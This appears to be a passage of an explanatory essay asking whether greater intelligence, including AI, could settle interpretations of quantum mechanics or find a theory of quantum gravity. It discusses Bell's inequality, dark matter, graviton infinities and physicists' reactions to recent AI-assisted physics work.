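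Knowing the complete laws would settle part of the dispute over how to interpret quantum mechanics. Collapse theories change Schrödinger's equation, and Bohm's theory adds an equation for how the particles move, so we could check whether the laws included either. The remaining interpretations use much the same mathematics and disagree about what it describes, and it is an open question whether a smarter mind could settle that disagreement by thinking.

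John Bell's work in the 1960s is a reason for some optimism. People had argued for decades about whether particles have definite properties before anyone measures them, and many assumed that no experiment could tell. Bell showed that one could. In a later version of his argument, two particles fly apart, and each meets a device that can make either of two measurements. Suppose each particle carries preset answers, *A* and *A*′ for one and *B* and *B*′ for the other, each of which is +1 or −1. Then

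*AB* + *AB*′ + *A*′*B* − *A*′*B*′ = *A*(*B* + *B*′) + *A*′(*B* − *B*′)

*B* and *B*′ are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is zero and the other is 2 or −2. The total is therefore always 2 or −2, and its average over many pairs can't exceed 2. Quantum mechanics predicts an average of up to 2√2 (about 2.83), and experiments agree. So the particles can't carry preset answers unless what happens to one can affect the other at a distance, as in Bohm's theory.

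Bell used mathematics that had been available for about thirty years, so a smarter mind might have found his argument in 1932. It might also find tests that we haven't thought of. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, a reprint of Gibney's article, reports that 58 percent of respondents expect experiments to help decide between interpretations.

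If two interpretations make identical predictions, reasoning might still show that one of them doesn't work. In the many-worlds interpretation, for instance, both readings occur even when |*a*|² is 0.9, so it is hard to say in what sense "up" is nine times as likely as "down". Physicists and philosophers have proposed answers, and a smarter mind might prove that one succeeds or that none can.

People have also ended disputes over questions the laws do not answer by dropping the question. Newton believed there was a fact about whether the solar system was at rest in absolute space, although by his own laws everything would look the same if it were moving at any constant velocity. Leibniz objected to differences that nobody could detect. Physicists later learned to write mechanics without absolute rest, and almost nobody now thinks the question has an answer. Many quantum physicists would like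 to drop the question of whether an unobserved electron goes through both slits in a barrier. In a Nature survey, 48 percent of respondents called it meaningless. But physicists do not agree on what there is instead, so this question has been harder to drop.

The physicist Robert Spekkens expects the correct interpretation of quantum mechanics to stand out because it is more coherent than anything before it. If he is right, a smarter mind might find it sooner than we will. Renato Renner is less hopeful. He thinks people choose an interpretation partly by deciding what they are willing to give up, and calls this "a very deeply emotional thing". If two interpretations survived every argument, greater intelligence alone would not be enough to choose between them.

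### If the laws are not complete

The laws physicists have are incomplete, though we have so far assumed complete ones. According to LIMS's *The elegant universe*, general relativity and quantum field theory each fail "where the other cannot be ignored". In general relativity, a mass curves space-time around its location. In quantum theory, a mass can be in a combination of two locations, and then it isn't clear how space-time should curve.

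Physicists can treat gravity like the other forces, as an exchange of particles, called gravitons, and this works as a first approximation. The corrections come from diagrams with closed loops, many of which give infinite answers. In Yang-Mills theory, physicists can absorb the infinities into a few constants and measure those. In gravity, each further round of corrections seems to need new constants, and nobody can measure infinitely many of them.

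Quantum corrections to gravity hardly matter at ordinary energies. At energy *E*, their relative size is roughly (*E*/*E*ₚ)², where *E*ₚ, the Planck energy, is about 10¹⁹ times the energy of a proton at rest. Even at the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator, it is about 10⁻³⁰. The corrections become important deep inside black holes and just after the big bang, where nobody can do experiments.

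Experiments that combine gravity and quantum mechanics at low energies have so far agreed with existing theory. IBTimes Australia's *Physicists Observe Einstein's Gravity Effect On Quantum Object In First-Of-Its-Kind Experiment* describes one such experiment, published in September 2026. Researchers split the quantum wave of individual rubidium atoms in two, held one part still, let the other fall, and then recombined them. The difference between the parts matched what Einstein's principle about free fall implies for a quantum wave. The experiment was hard to do, but a result that existing theory correctly predicts gives little guidance about what should replace that theory.

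Dark matter is a different sort of gap, because observations conflict with what we would expect. A star that circles a galaxy at distance *r* should have a speed *v* that roughly satisfies *v*² = *GM*/*r*, where *M* is the mass inside its orbit. Beyond most of the visible matter, *M* should hardly grow with distance, so a star four times as far out as another should move half as fast. In many galaxies, the two move at about the same speed. Either there is a great deal of matter we can't see, or the law of gravity is wrong at such distances.

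If the unseen matter consists of new particles, physicists will have to add them to the laws, but if it consists of small black holes left over from the early universe, they might need only a new fact about what the universe contains. In Afshordi and colleagues' survey, 27 percent of respondents chose new particles, 12 percent modified gravity, 5 percent such black holes and 21 percent some mixture.

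### Proving a theorem and choosing a principle

After OpenAI announced its proof that Yang-Mills theory exists, the obvious next question was whether AI could find a theory of quantum gravity. The physicists in *Why SA physicists think AI is far from a theory of everything* (van Rooyen, 2026) consider that a far harder problem. HeadTopics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* summarizes their reasons. Vishnu Jejjala of Wits University says that for Yang-Mills, people already had the theory and a strategy, and a computer could check the answer line by line. Choosing the right physical principles is a different task from proving a stated theorem. Jonathan Shock of the University of Cape Town adds that physicists don't agree on what there is to prove. He worries that without new data, an AI might find many theories that fit everything we know, with no way to choose among them.

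Calculation is no longer the main obstacle. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test of 50 unpublished problems, each of which would take a leading physicist about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them and found mistakes in some of the human answers. But all of these problems were well defined, unlike the biggest open questions in physics.

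A paper from November 25 shows how much work an AI can now do on such a question without settling it. Chundawat (2026) reports in *Stanford Researcher Proposes Quantum Gravity Framework Using AI* that Venkatesa Chandrasekaran wrote the 83-page paper with GPT-6 Astra. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*, he gets a finite answer for a two-graviton process that traditionally gives an infinite one. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri thinks the work would once have taken years. Jonathan Oppenheim, another physicist, replied that it solves none of the serious problems, and Hontas Farmer replied that it offers nothing anyone could test. Days earlier, Farmer (2026) had argued in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* that physicists mainly lack the evidence to choose between existing theories.

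The other side also has a good case, starting with how Einstein found general relativity. He knew that objects of different mass fall at the same rate, and he already had special relativity. Astronomers had known about Mercury's extra motion since 1859, and Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s. Einstein still needed eight years, from 1907 to 1915, and a better reasoner with the same information could presumably have finished sooner. In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) observe that symmetry, simplicity and new mathematics have often led physicists to a theory before any experiment tested it. They think current AI systems cannot invent such principles, but that people could build this skill into them.

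Consistency alone can also reveal a surprising amount about physical laws. In the 1960s, Steven Weinberg and others showed that, under fairly general assumptions, any quantum theory of a massless particle with the graviton's spin must reproduce general relativity at low energies. So a mind that knew quantum theory and special relativity could arrive at general relativity without knowing about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. If only one theory can consistently combine gravity with quantum mechanics, a strong enough reasoner could find that one too.

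The physicist Matthew Schwartz suspects that our limited intelligence keeps us from answering these questions. In a talk reported by Physics World, he suggested that people may never understand a theory of everything, as cats will never understand chess, while machines grow about tenfold each year. By growth he meant the number of adjustable values in the models, which is a very rough measure of intelligence. But he could be right that the data we already have contain clues nobody has been clever enough to use.

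Nobody knows whether mathematical consistency allows only one theory of physics. Many string theorists once hoped it did, but string theory now seems to allow an enormous number of possible universes, so physicists would have to observe ours to find out which one it is. Physicists have also gone wrong by trusting elegance. Many expected the Large Hadron Collider to find the particles that supersymmetry predicts, but it has not.

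Shock and Schwartz may both be partly right. A smarter mind could probably rule out many theories that we can't, using only existing measurements. If several survived, it would need new data, but it might be much better than we are at finding an experiment to tell them apart. In 2017, two groups of physicists proposed putting each of two tiny masses into a combination of two places and testing whether gravity alone can entangle them, that is, link their quantum states. If it can, gravity is not an ordinary classical field. That would count against the view, held by 18 percent of Afshordi and colleagues' respondents, that gravity isn't quantum at all. The experiment needs no collider, but it is extremely difficult because the masses must be heavy enough for their gravity to matter and isolated enough to stay in two places at once.
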